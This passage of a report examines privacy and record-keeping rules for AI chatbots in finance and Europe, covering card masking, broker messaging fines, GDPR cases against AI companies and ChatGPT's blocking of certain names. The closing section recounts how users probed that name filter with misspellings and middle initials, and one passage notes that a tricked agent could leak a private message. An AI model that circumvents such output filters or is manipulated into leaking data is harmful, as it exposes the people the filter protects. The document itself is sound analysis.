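The two rules conflict only over the card's security code. Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep the originals of business messages it receives, and this message is one because it contains an order. When a customer sends card data that the firm didn't ask for, PCI DSS requires the firm either to secure the whole channel to the card standard or to delete the data and take steps to stop customers from sending card data that way.

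The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024) recognises a "legal exception" for a firm that would break the law by following a card rule, but a contract or a lawyer's advice isn't enough. It is unclear whether a broker could use the exception here, because the SEC's rule doesn't mention stray security codes, or whether the card rule applies in full, since Mercer wasn't making a payment and so there was nothing to authorise. The simplest solution is probably to remove the code in the customer's browser, so the broker never receives it.

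### Checking a card number

A filter can recognise card numbers unusually well because the last digit is a check digit, chosen to make the whole number pass a test called the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the filter doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If the card number is valid, the total is a multiple of 10.

In Mercer's number, which is a standard test number, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s. They give 8 + (7 × 2) = 22. The other eight 1s add 8, for a total of 30, so the number is valid. If he had typed 2 as the last digit, the total would have been 31 and the number would have failed.

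Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of 10, so about one random string in ten passes. Suppose a month of chats contains 1,000 correctly typed card numbers and 9,000 other 16-digit strings, such as payment references. A filter that looked only for 16 digits would mask all 9,000 of the other strings. A filter that also used the checksum would mask about 900 of them, and checking the opening digits against those that card companies use would reduce this further.

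The checksum also makes the choice of threshold matter much less. A string that passes has about a 53% chance of being a card number (1,000 in 1,900), and a string that fails has almost none. In the earlier invented example, the people affected wanted a threshold of 0.20 and a firm that feared penalties wanted 0.05. With the checksum, both thresholds would mask the same strings, so the penalty would cause no extra over-blocking.

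Names, unlike card numbers, have no checksum to help confirm a match. In a request from Grant Mercer to sell 40 shares of Ford, a detector might score "Mercer" at 0.90, "Grant" at 0.60 and "Ford" at 0.55. A threshold of 0.7 would leave the customer's first name in the text. A threshold of 0.5 would remove it, but would also remove "Ford", so the assistant couldn't tell which stock to sell. Financial text contains many such names, including Chase, Morgan and Schwab, so a stricter filter removes more of what the assistant needs. If a firm sets one strict threshold for every type of data, the card filter will do little damage but the name filter will do a lot.

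The card filter has weaknesses too. It misses a number with one mistyped digit, and a thief who realised that one digit was wrong could narrow the real number down to 16 possibilities, because only one replacement digit at each of the 16 positions makes the checksum valid. The strictest card rule covers security codes, which are among the hardest items for software to recognise. The checksum doesn't apply to them, so the filter has to use the surrounding words to tell whether "737" is a code, a price or an aircraft model.

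### Fines for missing messages

Penalties for brokers that failed to keep messages have been far larger than the Gramm-Leach-Bliley penalties described earlier. The SEC took action against 77 brokers between 2021 and 2024 over business conducted by private text or in apps such as WhatsApp, according to Investment Executive's *Fitting securities rules for modern tech*. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* puts the penalties from the SEC's messaging cases at more than $2.2 billion. JPMorgan's brokerage arm alone paid the SEC $125 million in December 2021.

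The size of a fine doesn't follow the number of lost messages. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports that 26 firms paid nearly $393 million in 2024, an average of about $15 million each, and that FINRA fined Ally Invest $850,000 for losing more than 22 million messages through technical errors, or about four cents per message. The regulators and firms were different, but the gap suggests that a broker risks a larger fine when staff avoid the archive than when the archive fails.

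SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, complains that the SEC applies a strict liability standard, under which a firm's good-faith efforts to comply don't protect it. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, SIFMA asks for a narrower duty, safe harbours, and an end to the requirement that cloud companies holding a broker's records formally promise the SEC access to them. That requirement gives a broker one more reason to keep its archive away from its AI supplier. SIFMA's members paid many of the fines, so its account of the rules isn't neutral, but a broker facing strict liability has an obvious reason to archive everything.

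An archive that holds everything can hurt customers if someone breaks into it, but it also preserves evidence of what a broker told them, which matters if the broker later denies it. Fines for missing records therefore protect customers indirectly, and the SEC can impose them even if no customer has lost money.

The messaging fines concerned people's texts, and it is less clear what a broker must keep from an AI assistant. A message the assistant sends to a customer about a trade is a business communication like any other. An employee's private question to the assistant is harder to classify. The *GenAI* section of FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report says that existing rules apply to AI, and lists storing logs of prompts and outputs among the practices that firms "may want to consider".

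The new duty to keep prompts that some commentators see here rests on that one advisory sentence, as Archive Intel points out. Archive Intel's reading is more credible because the company sells archiving to financial firms and would profit from a wider duty. A broker may have good reasons to keep every prompt, but it can't say that FINRA requires it.

FINRA's rules on supervision could affect the assistant's answers more directly. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) explains that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or, if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, as a retail communication. A senior employee must generally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it, which is practical for a prewritten answer but impossible for one generated during a conversation. A cautious broker might therefore limit its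 chatbot to approved answers, and customers with unusual questions would get less help.

Both regulators are reconsidering these rules. On 9 July, FINRA (2026) proposed supervising retail communications according to their risk, and took comments until 11 September. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) ranks the proposal among the most significant changes in this area in over a decade. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". If the SEC narrows the duty and brokers then keep fewer AI logs, that would be good evidence that the old rule determined what they kept.

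### Banks' limits on chatbots

In February 2023 JPMorgan restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT. Within days the press reported similar limits at Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo. News reports linked these limits to the messaging fines. The link is plausible because a broker's archive does not capture conversations on a public website.

The reported reasons were more general. A person familiar with JPMorgan's decision told CNN that it was part of the bank's normal controls on outside software and no particular incident had prompted it. Deutsche Bank cited data protection. These statements don't support the press's explanation, but they don't rule it out either, because a bank might not want to mention a fine it had recently paid.

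The breadth of the restrictions is some evidence that record-keeping was not their only cause. Rule 17a-4 covers brokers, while the reports described restrictions on bank employees in general. A mortgage employee could leak a customer's income to a chatbot without breaking any SEC record-keeping rule, and a bank worried about leaks would restrict that employee too.

Banks later allowed AI in forms they could control. By mid-2025 JPMorgan had given its own assistant, which runs on outside companies' models, to about 200,000 employees, and Goldman Sachs had opened one to its whole staff. These tools let a bank decide who has access, which data the model receives and what goes into the logs. That control would address worries about both leaks and missing records, so the change doesn't show which worry came first.

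FINRA reports that in 2026 brokers' most common use of generative AI is summarising documents and extracting information from them. Firms have started mainly with internal work, where a mistake reaches an employee before it reaches a customer. The largest American banks helped Anthropic design its system for storing prompts under the customer's control. By then, banks had largely settled that staff may write prompts and were negotiating over who holds them.

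A bank could provide better evidence by publishing its AI policies for brokerage staff alongside those for its other staff. If only the brokers had to use an assistant that archives every prompt, record-keeping rules would be the likely cause. If all staff had the same assistant with the same logs, data security or convenience would explain the bank's choice at least as well.

### A privacy check inside a compliance score

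*Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes a system at eBay in which privacy is one of several requirements. When a buyer disputes a card payment, the system helps prepare the case against the claim. It reads evidence such as delivery scans and messages, masks identifiers, and has an AI model write several drafts of a summary at once.

The system then checks each draft for personal data, unsuitable content, correct format and compliance with the rules for disputes. Each check j gives the draft a mark g between 0 and 1 and has a weight w. The compliance score is the weighted average:

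C = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

If a draft reaches the required score, the system stops and returns the best draft so far. Otherwise it writes more drafts until time runs out. A typical run makes five attempts, finishes within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance.

A draft can have a high average score and still leak personal data. Suppose there are twelve checks of equal weight, and a draft passes eleven but reveals the buyer's account number. It scores 11/12, or 91.7%, which is above the typical result. To make sure that such a draft fails a 91% threshold, the firm would have to give the privacy check more than 9% of the total weight, or reject any draft that fails that check. Agaram Sundar and Morabia don't publish eBay's weights or threshold, so the 91% doesn't show how often personal data gets through.

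The paper is also inconsistent about what happens when every draft falls short, which is important for a privacy safeguard. Its diagram sends weak or risky cases to a person for review, but its published pseudocode simply returns the best draft when time runs out.

The system's side won 45.7% of 659 disputes, compared with 34.6% of 1,548 disputes in a comparison group. Agaram Sundar and Morabia warn that the cases were not randomly assigned. In their data, fraud claims made up about three-quarters of the system's cases but less than half of the comparison group's, and both groups won fraud claims much more often than claims that an item never arrived. With the same mix of the two types, the comparison group would have won about 43%, narrowing the gap from 11 points to roughly 3.

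The system won 1.8 percentage points more of the fraud cases, a difference that could easily be chance. It won 7.5 points more of the cases about missing items, which is just statistically significant. Reviewers rated most of the generated evidence 3 out of 5.

A higher win rate is good for the seller, but a buyer whose parcel didn't arrive is worse off if the system argues the seller's case more persuasively. The study doesn't measure how often the right party won. Strict masking could make wrong results more likely, because an address or tracking number may be the best evidence of where a parcel went.

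### What customers lose

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC, including $5.7 billion to investment scams. They lost more through bank transfers and cryptocurrency than through all other payment methods combined. The largest losses have little to do with names or card numbers in AI logs. In many of these cases a criminal persuades the victim to send the money, and masking the victim's name in a chatbot's prompt would not prevent this. If the victim mentions the payment to the bank's assistant before sending it, the assistant has a better chance of recognising the scam if it can read the payee's name.

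Stolen card details also cause losses, but the cardholder often doesn't bear them. Federal law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, so banks and shops pay for most of the fraud. This helps explain why the card rules fit the harm unusually well. The companies that wrote the rules work with the banks that pay for fraud, and they used contracts, rather than a privacy law, to ban the storage of the code a thief needs to shop online.

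There is much less evidence about wrong answers. In a 2023 report on chatbots, the CFPB estimated that 37% of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described complaints from customers who got inaccurate information, couldn't reach a person or couldn't get the chatbot to recognise that they were disputing a charge. It didn't estimate how often these problems happened or what they cost. The bureau received about 3.2 million complaints on all subjects in 2024, but it sorts them by product and problem, so nobody can count those caused by a chatbot.

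An assistant can follow all the privacy rules above and still cost a customer money by leaving out advice. Mercer told the broker's assistant that someone had stolen his debit card, which came from another bank. He can lose at most $50 to unauthorised payments if he tells that bank within two business days of discovering the theft, but up to $500, and eventually more, if he waits longer. An assistant that masked his card number and sold his shares, but didn't tell him to call the bank, could cost him an extra $450.

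If the assistant had wrongly assured him that the broker would report the theft, the broker's archive would contain the proof. A customer who got the same false assurance from an ordinary bank's chatbot would have less to rely on, because the SEC's three-year rule doesn't cover that conversation. Federal rules on electronic payments require banks to keep evidence of their compliance for two years, but that probably doesn't include every chat. A bank that deleted its logs early to reduce the damage from a breach might also delete the customer's best evidence against it.

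## European regulators and the design of chatbots and agents

European regulators can order a company to change an AI product or stop processing people's data without fining it first. Italy and Ireland have applied the GDPR to AI companies very differently. Italy's regulator issued a public ban and later a fine, which a court annulled, while Ireland's regulator mostly negotiates with companies before they launch. Companies changed their products in both countries, but there is much less evidence that the changes protected people from harm.

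### What the GDPR requires of an AI product

A company needs a legal basis before it trains or runs a model on personal data. It can ask for consent, but AI developers often rely on "legitimate interest" instead. To do so, the company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh that interest. People can object to processing based on legitimate interest, so the company has to build some way for them to opt out.

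As with stored prompts, legitimate interest isn't enough for training on data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects. Companies usually need explicit consent.

Whatever its legal basis, the company must also tell people what it will do with their data (transparency), use no more data than it needs (data minimisation) and build these protections into the product from the start (protection by design). Italy's regulator based its demand for age checks on protection by design.

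In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, explained how data protection rules apply to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. Ireland had requested the opinion, and the review took 14 weeks, according to GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern*. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Safeguards such as opt-outs and output filters can help a developer pass the legitimate-interest test. Unlawful training can also make it unlawful for another company to deploy the model, so a bank or hospital has a reason to ask how its supplier trained it.

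When a company's processing affects people in several countries, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads for Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI, among others, according to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. A company without an EU establishment can face each national regulator separately, as OpenAI did in early 2023.

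### Italy's ban and fine

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It could also have shown them subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

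On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures, most of them due by the end of the month. The table, based on Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), combines some of the measures.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain the training to users and to other people whose data it had collected | Published a privacy notice and linked to it from the login and registration pages |
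| Let both groups object to training | Added opt-out forms |
| Let people correct false output about them, or have the data deleted | Took requests by email or form while it researched correction |
| Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask every user's age | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to declare that they were over 13 |
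| Introduce real age verification by 30 September 2023 | Chose Yoti, an age-checking company, on 29 September |
| Run a media campaign agreed with the Garante | Bought newspaper space without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the ban. The case began with a leak, but none of the nine measures dealt with the bug behind it, which OpenAI had fixed itself. The Garante instead used the case to change how OpenAI told people about training and checked users' ages.

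The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the leak, had started training without identifying a legal basis, had provided inadequate notices, and had no age verification. It also objected that OpenAI had never run the campaign required in 2023.

The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court upheld OpenAI's objection about jurisdiction, one of ten it had raised, and so did not need to decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

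OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. The Garante began formal proceedings in January 2024, and on 15 February the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The court ruled that it could do so only if it had already made its final decision, which it had not. It should therefore have sent the file to Ireland, as other national regulators did.

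In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up the original allegations. It calls the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, a "strategic lever for risk management". This is a problem for anyone who hopes that fines will reflect harm, since OpenAI avoided this one by opening an office. In March the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, and in June ADVANT Nctm wrote that the Italian case was over "for now".

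### Ireland's talks with companies

Supervisors at the Data Protection Commission (DPC) usually see an AI product before the public does. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the process as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries, in which staff try to influence a product's design before it processes anyone's data. A company sends risk assessments and other documents, and the supervisors reply with recommendations. Taking part doesn't protect the company later. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes the DPC's warning that early talks give no "carte blanche or advance approval".

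Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in September that it had secured "significant improvements" in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. A deputy commissioner told Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter.

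Transparency was the most visible problem, coming up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies had a reason to say little. For example, criminals might evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The DPC holds that a company has to inform people before it uses their data, and that explaining afterwards doesn't make up for failing to do so. It also objects to notices that are hard to find or that appear only in features people never open.

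The DPC is assessing its own work here, and the number of products it discussed doesn't show how much they changed. Its September announcement doesn't state how many of its recommendations companies followed or rejected, so the individual cases are better evidence.

In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on public posts by adults in Europe. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection form, partial removal of identifying details and filters on the model's output. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) finds that the new terms bear little resemblance to the original plan. That seems to overstate the change, since Meta still trains on the public posts of Europeans who don't object, which was the main point of the plan.

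The DPC was tougher on X, which had already begun to train its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the training. No lead regulator had used that power against an AI system before. X gave a permanent undertaking in September, and the case ended without a fine. But the undertaking covered only posts X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok.

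The most recent case concerns AI agents that can read a person's email and direct messages. Several companies had planned to train models on what their agents found there but have committed not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. The regulator called such training a serious intrusion and a breach of the GDPR. It did not name the companies, so outsiders can't yet check whether they keep that commitment.

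### Orders in Belgium and Germany

Two decisions from autumn 2026 provide a useful check, because neither involved a ban or talks before launch.

Belgium's Autorité de protection des données reported on 17 November, in *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, that it had reprimanded the unnamed maker of an app for creating personalised chatbots, which trained its model on users' chats. The regulator accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis for training on ordinary chats, partly because users could reasonably expect it, but found that the company needed explicit consent for sensitive ones. The company had 30 days to appeal and four months to comply. If it missed the compliance deadline, it would have to pay €1,000 a day for each of two violations, or about €730,000 over a year.

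Separating sensitive chats from harmless ones is harder than the order suggests. A user who types "Can't make Mass on Sunday, the chemo has wiped me out" has revealed her religion and her illness in a remark about her weekend. The company could ask every user for explicit consent, or it could filter sensitive chats out of the training data. A strict filter would do less damage here than one in a hospital, because if it wrongly drops a harmless chat, the company loses one training example and the user still gets her answer. Over time, though, the model might become worse at talking about illness.

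A consumer group sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in Cologne over its chatbot, My AI. On 17 September the regional court barred Snap from using My AI chats for advertising without a legal basis. It also banned pre-ticked consent boxes and the default selection of alcohol and gambling as advertising topics for minors. Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, notes that each ban applies only to practices shown in particular screenshots, so Snap may be able to avoid them by redesigning a screen. He found nothing in the published documents about whether Snap had appealed.

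The lawsuit avoided the problem that defeated the Italian fine, because a consumer group can go to a civil court without waiting for the lead regulator. But the judgment still came nearly three years after the group sent its first warning letter in October 2023.

### Why companies changed their products

| Case | Pressure | Change to the product | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | Temporary ban | Notices, opt-outs, questions about age | Fine of €15 million, annulled |
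| Meta, Ireland, 2024–25 | Talks | Training paused for nearly a year, then resumed with more safeguards | No fine |
| X, Ireland, 2024 | Urgent court case | Stopped training Grok on some European posts | No fine in that case |
| Several companies, Ireland, 2026 | Talks | Dropped plans to train on private messages | No fine |
| Chatbot app, Belgium, 2026 | Complaint and order | Updated its privacy policy during the case; sensitive chats still to fix | €2,000 a day if late |
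| Snap, Germany, 2026 | Lawsuit | Three practices banned | Up to €250,000 for each new breach |

The Italian fine can't have directly caused OpenAI's changes, because it came 18 months after them. OpenAI may have feared a fine in 2023, but the ban was the more immediate threat. The ban can't have cost OpenAI much in lost Italian sales, though. OpenAI complained in 2024 that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €750,000. OpenAI was more likely worried that other countries would copy Italy. Regulators in France, Spain, Poland and several German states began looking at ChatGPT within weeks.

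Delay probably mattered most to Meta, which was trying to train a model while its competitors continued their own work. X gave in only after the DPC went to court, but then did so within about a month. Reputation is the hardest motive to separate from the rest, because customers would have been angry to discover that a company was training a model on their private messages, even where this was legal. Some of the plans that the DPC stopped in December might therefore have failed anyway.

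Legal costs don't explain much. The Court of Rome split the costs between the two sides, and the Cologne court ordered Snap to repay €242.99 for the warning letter and pay the costs of a case the court valued at €22,500.

Most of the successful interventions concerned future conduct. A company can escape a ban, a delay or a daily penalty by changing the product. It can't escape a fine for past conduct that way, so it has more reason to fight the fine in court, and it may win. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over advertising, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules. The Belgian and German penalties are aimed at future conduct, but it is too early to know whether they will change what either company does.

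The threat of exclusion also works only on companies that want to stay in the market. Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025 because its maker wouldn't engage with the GDPR, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. Italians who kept using the chatbot by other means didn't get better notice or a way to opt out.

Comparing the same product in different countries is a better test of the law's effect than the companies' explanations. When Meta resumed training in 2025, Europeans had a form for objecting to the use of their public posts, and Americans had no equivalent. The GDPR very likely explains that difference. By contrast, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a switch to keep their chats out of training. The timing suggests that the Italian order helped people outside Italy, though OpenAI may already have been working on the switch.

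### Whether people were better protected

A ten-year-old could easily get past the age question that OpenAI added in April 2023 by entering an earlier year of birth. Children do this often. Ofcom, the British media regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of eight- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult's age on it.

Yoti's checks are harder to fool. A user can show an identity document or take a selfie from which software estimates their age. OpenAI told the Garante that the estimates were wrong by 1.79 years on average. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is 1.79 × √(π/2), or about 2.24 years. Who gets in then depends heavily on the minimum estimated age required for access.

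| Estimated age needed to pass | Children who have just turned 12 and get in | Children who have just turned 15 and are refused |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 33% | 19% |
| 16 | 4% | 67% |

A pass mark of 16 keeps out nearly all the 12-year-olds, but most 15-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way, even though OpenAI's rules let them use ChatGPT with a parent's permission. As with masking, the GDPR penalises the company for admitting children who are too young but not for turning away those who are allowed to use the service. The checks also create a new privacy risk because users have to trust another company, Yoti, with their face or identity document, although Yoti does not pass the data on to OpenAI.

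Stopping a 12-year-old from using a chatbot doesn't necessarily prevent harm either. That depends on what the chatbot would have told the child and what the child uses instead. In September 2025, a few weeks after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, the company announced a system to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. The addition of another system suggests that the 2023 checks had not solved the problem.

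Opt-outs are difficult to judge. The DPC did not give the number of people who use them, the obvious first measure, in its September announcement or its December statement. A low number could mean that people don't mind or that they never found the form. A regulator could tell which by asking a random sample of users whether they knew about the opt-out and what they would choose, then comparing their answers with their actual settings.

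An opt-out can also fail to protect the person most at risk. Suppose Aoife connects an AI agent to her email, which contains a message from her brother Conor about his HIV test. Aoife can switch off training in her settings, but Conor has no account with the company. In theory he has a right to object, but he can't use it because he doesn't know the agent has read his message.

A commitment not to train on anyone's private messages protects Conor without requiring him to do anything. In principle, it is the most valuable change either regulator has obtained. But it covers only training, so Aoife's agent can still read his message, store it or, if an attacker tricks it, send it to somebody else. The DPC is still examining the other risks of agents.

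It is unclear how much harm the ban on training prevents. A model might repeat Conor's secret to a stranger, but most individual messages never reappear in a model's output, and filters would catch some that did. The March 2023 leak exposed people's details more directly, through a fault in ordinary software that training rules could not have prevented.

### Critics on both sides

The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum essay, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", is accurate, but it covers only decisions about the launch of ChatGPT, from November 2022 to March 2023. The Garante also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, and Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports a €158,000 fine against the company behind Character.AI.

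The essay's criticism is more persuasive on precedent. A private agreement between Meta and the DPC improves one product, but a smaller company can't read it to learn what the law requires. Opinion 28/2024 provides some guidance, but the Board left much of the balancing to be done case by case. The Cross-Border Data Forum essay also concedes that the regulators' interventions changed products. *AI* (2026), by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has brought many GDPR complaints, notes that most large American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. This gives the DPC a reason not to drive them away, whether or not it acts on it.

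Other critics think that Europeans have lost more from delayed products than they have gained in privacy. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after the DPC complained that it hadn't received enough information, and released it a month later. Meta launched its assistant in the United States in September 2023 but didn't release it in the EU until March 2025, and then only in a limited version. Meta called the 2024 pause a step backwards for European innovation.

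The harm from such delays is hard to estimate. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the Italian ban by tracking programmers' work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The first version of their study, in 2023, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. A later version with a much larger sample found that the ban briefly helped less experienced programmers, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The effects of losing a chatbot for a month in 2023 are also a poor guide to the effects of losing a much more capable agent for a month in 2026.

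Not every late launch in Europe is due to the GDPR. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, when it held back its AI features in 2024. A company may also simply launch first in its largest market and blame regulation when Europeans complain.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is considering amendments that would make AI training easier to justify. In its October position, the Council of the EU backs a new Article 88bis, which would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many companies already rely on this basis, but the new article would settle a legal argument that has given regulators leverage over companies such as Meta.

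Privacy groups and business groups both dislike the Council's text. noyb calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that its apparent safeguards, including the right to object, already apply to companies. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplification. The Council did keep the existing definition of personal data, rejecting a European Commission plan to exempt some data from the GDPR when names are replaced by codes.

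noyb is right that repeating an existing right adds no new protection. But its claim that companies could do almost anything with people's data goes too far if the right to object remains and regulators enforce it. Much would depend on whether they still required companies to show that people's interests don't outweigh their own, or treated the new article as having answered that question.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. He writes that Germany's objections mostly concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, which may be why noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI clause.

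The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. In October, Ströbele Romero (2026) described its political groups as still far apart in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. According to White, the Council's text would also permit some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. That could eventually weaken the Belgian regulator's demand for explicit consent, but the chatbot company's four months will probably run out before the law changes.

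## Names that ChatGPT would not write

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and chatbots sometimes invent facts about real people. From early 2023 until at least the end of 2024, OpenAI dealt with a few such cases by cutting ChatGPT off when it was about to write the person's name. Based on the evidence, a GDPR request is the likely cause for only one of the six names that users found, although many users blamed the GDPR for the cutoffs.

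### How the filter worked

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". It stopped partway through its answer and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". Users soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, American law professors; David Faber, a television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, then a board member of Italy's Garante. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again by the following Tuesday, but still not the other five.

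*ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"* (Felton, 2024) found that ChatGPT could write the misspelling "David Meyer" without an error. Zittrain got it to write his own name by including his middle initial, as he explains in an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). But 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left still ended the chat.

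These results suggest that a separate program checked each answer against a list of names as ChatGPT wrote, and stopped the answer when it found an exact match. Spelling the name backwards in the prompt didn't avoid the check, because the model then wrote it forwards in the answer. Zittrain noticed that answers sometimes stopped just before his name and sometimes a few syllables into it, which also fits a check running alongside the model.

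The model itself could write the names. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, points out that the error affected only ChatGPT and not the API. Another company's app built on the API could therefore have repeated a false story about Hood that ChatGPT could not, and the story would have hurt him just as much. OpenAI may have filtered only ChatGPT because far more people used it, or because other companies would share the blame for what their own apps wrote.

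### The evidence for each name

Hood's case is the clearest. In 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery, when he was a whistleblower. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* recalls that one of its readers reported the error with Hood's name about a month later. According to TechSpot, OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements and did so by filtering his name. He never sued. The timing is good evidence that a legal threat caused the block, but the threat concerned defamation, not privacy.

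Scorza is the only one of the six reported to have made a GDPR request. He said on X that he had used the right to be forgotten to demand that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from producing content about him. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this is why ChatGPT couldn't write his name, though it is hard to think of a better explanation.

Turley complained publicly in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. He told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. OpenAI probably blocked his name because of the false story or the publicity about it.

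Zittrain never objected to anything ChatGPT wrote about him. OpenAI told him that it had checked the names of a few professors around 2023 and added his to the list because of what it found. This is the best-explained case apart from Hood's, and it involved no request or threat. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a future complaint, or simply to stop ChatGPT from making things up about him.

Nobody has found out why ChatGPT would not write Faber's name. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) adds that the tool had flagged it for privacy protection, but OpenAI wouldn't discuss the circumstances. Many users suspected a request from David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. He denied making one, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't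 Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024).

A GDPR cause is therefore unproved for all six names. But OpenAI told Zittrain that it put names on the list either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the person, so the GDPR probably accounts for some of the list. Fear of lawsuits doesn't fully explain the list either. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued OpenAI over a false claim that he had embezzled money, yet his name was not among those that users reported. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

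### Why the law invites a blunt filter

Under the GDPR, a company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. People can also ask the company to correct their data and, in many cases, to erase it. A bank with the wrong birthday for a customer can find the entry in its database and change it.

A trained model has no entry for a person that a developer could correct or delete. It consists of billions of numbers that together determine which word is likely to come next. A false claim about someone may not be stored in those numbers, because the model can compose it for the first time when somebody asks. *ChatGPT's Voldemort*, from heise online, explains that nobody can delete information from a model after training, and that developers can only train it further to avoid certain answers. Further training makes a false answer less likely but can't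 rule it out.

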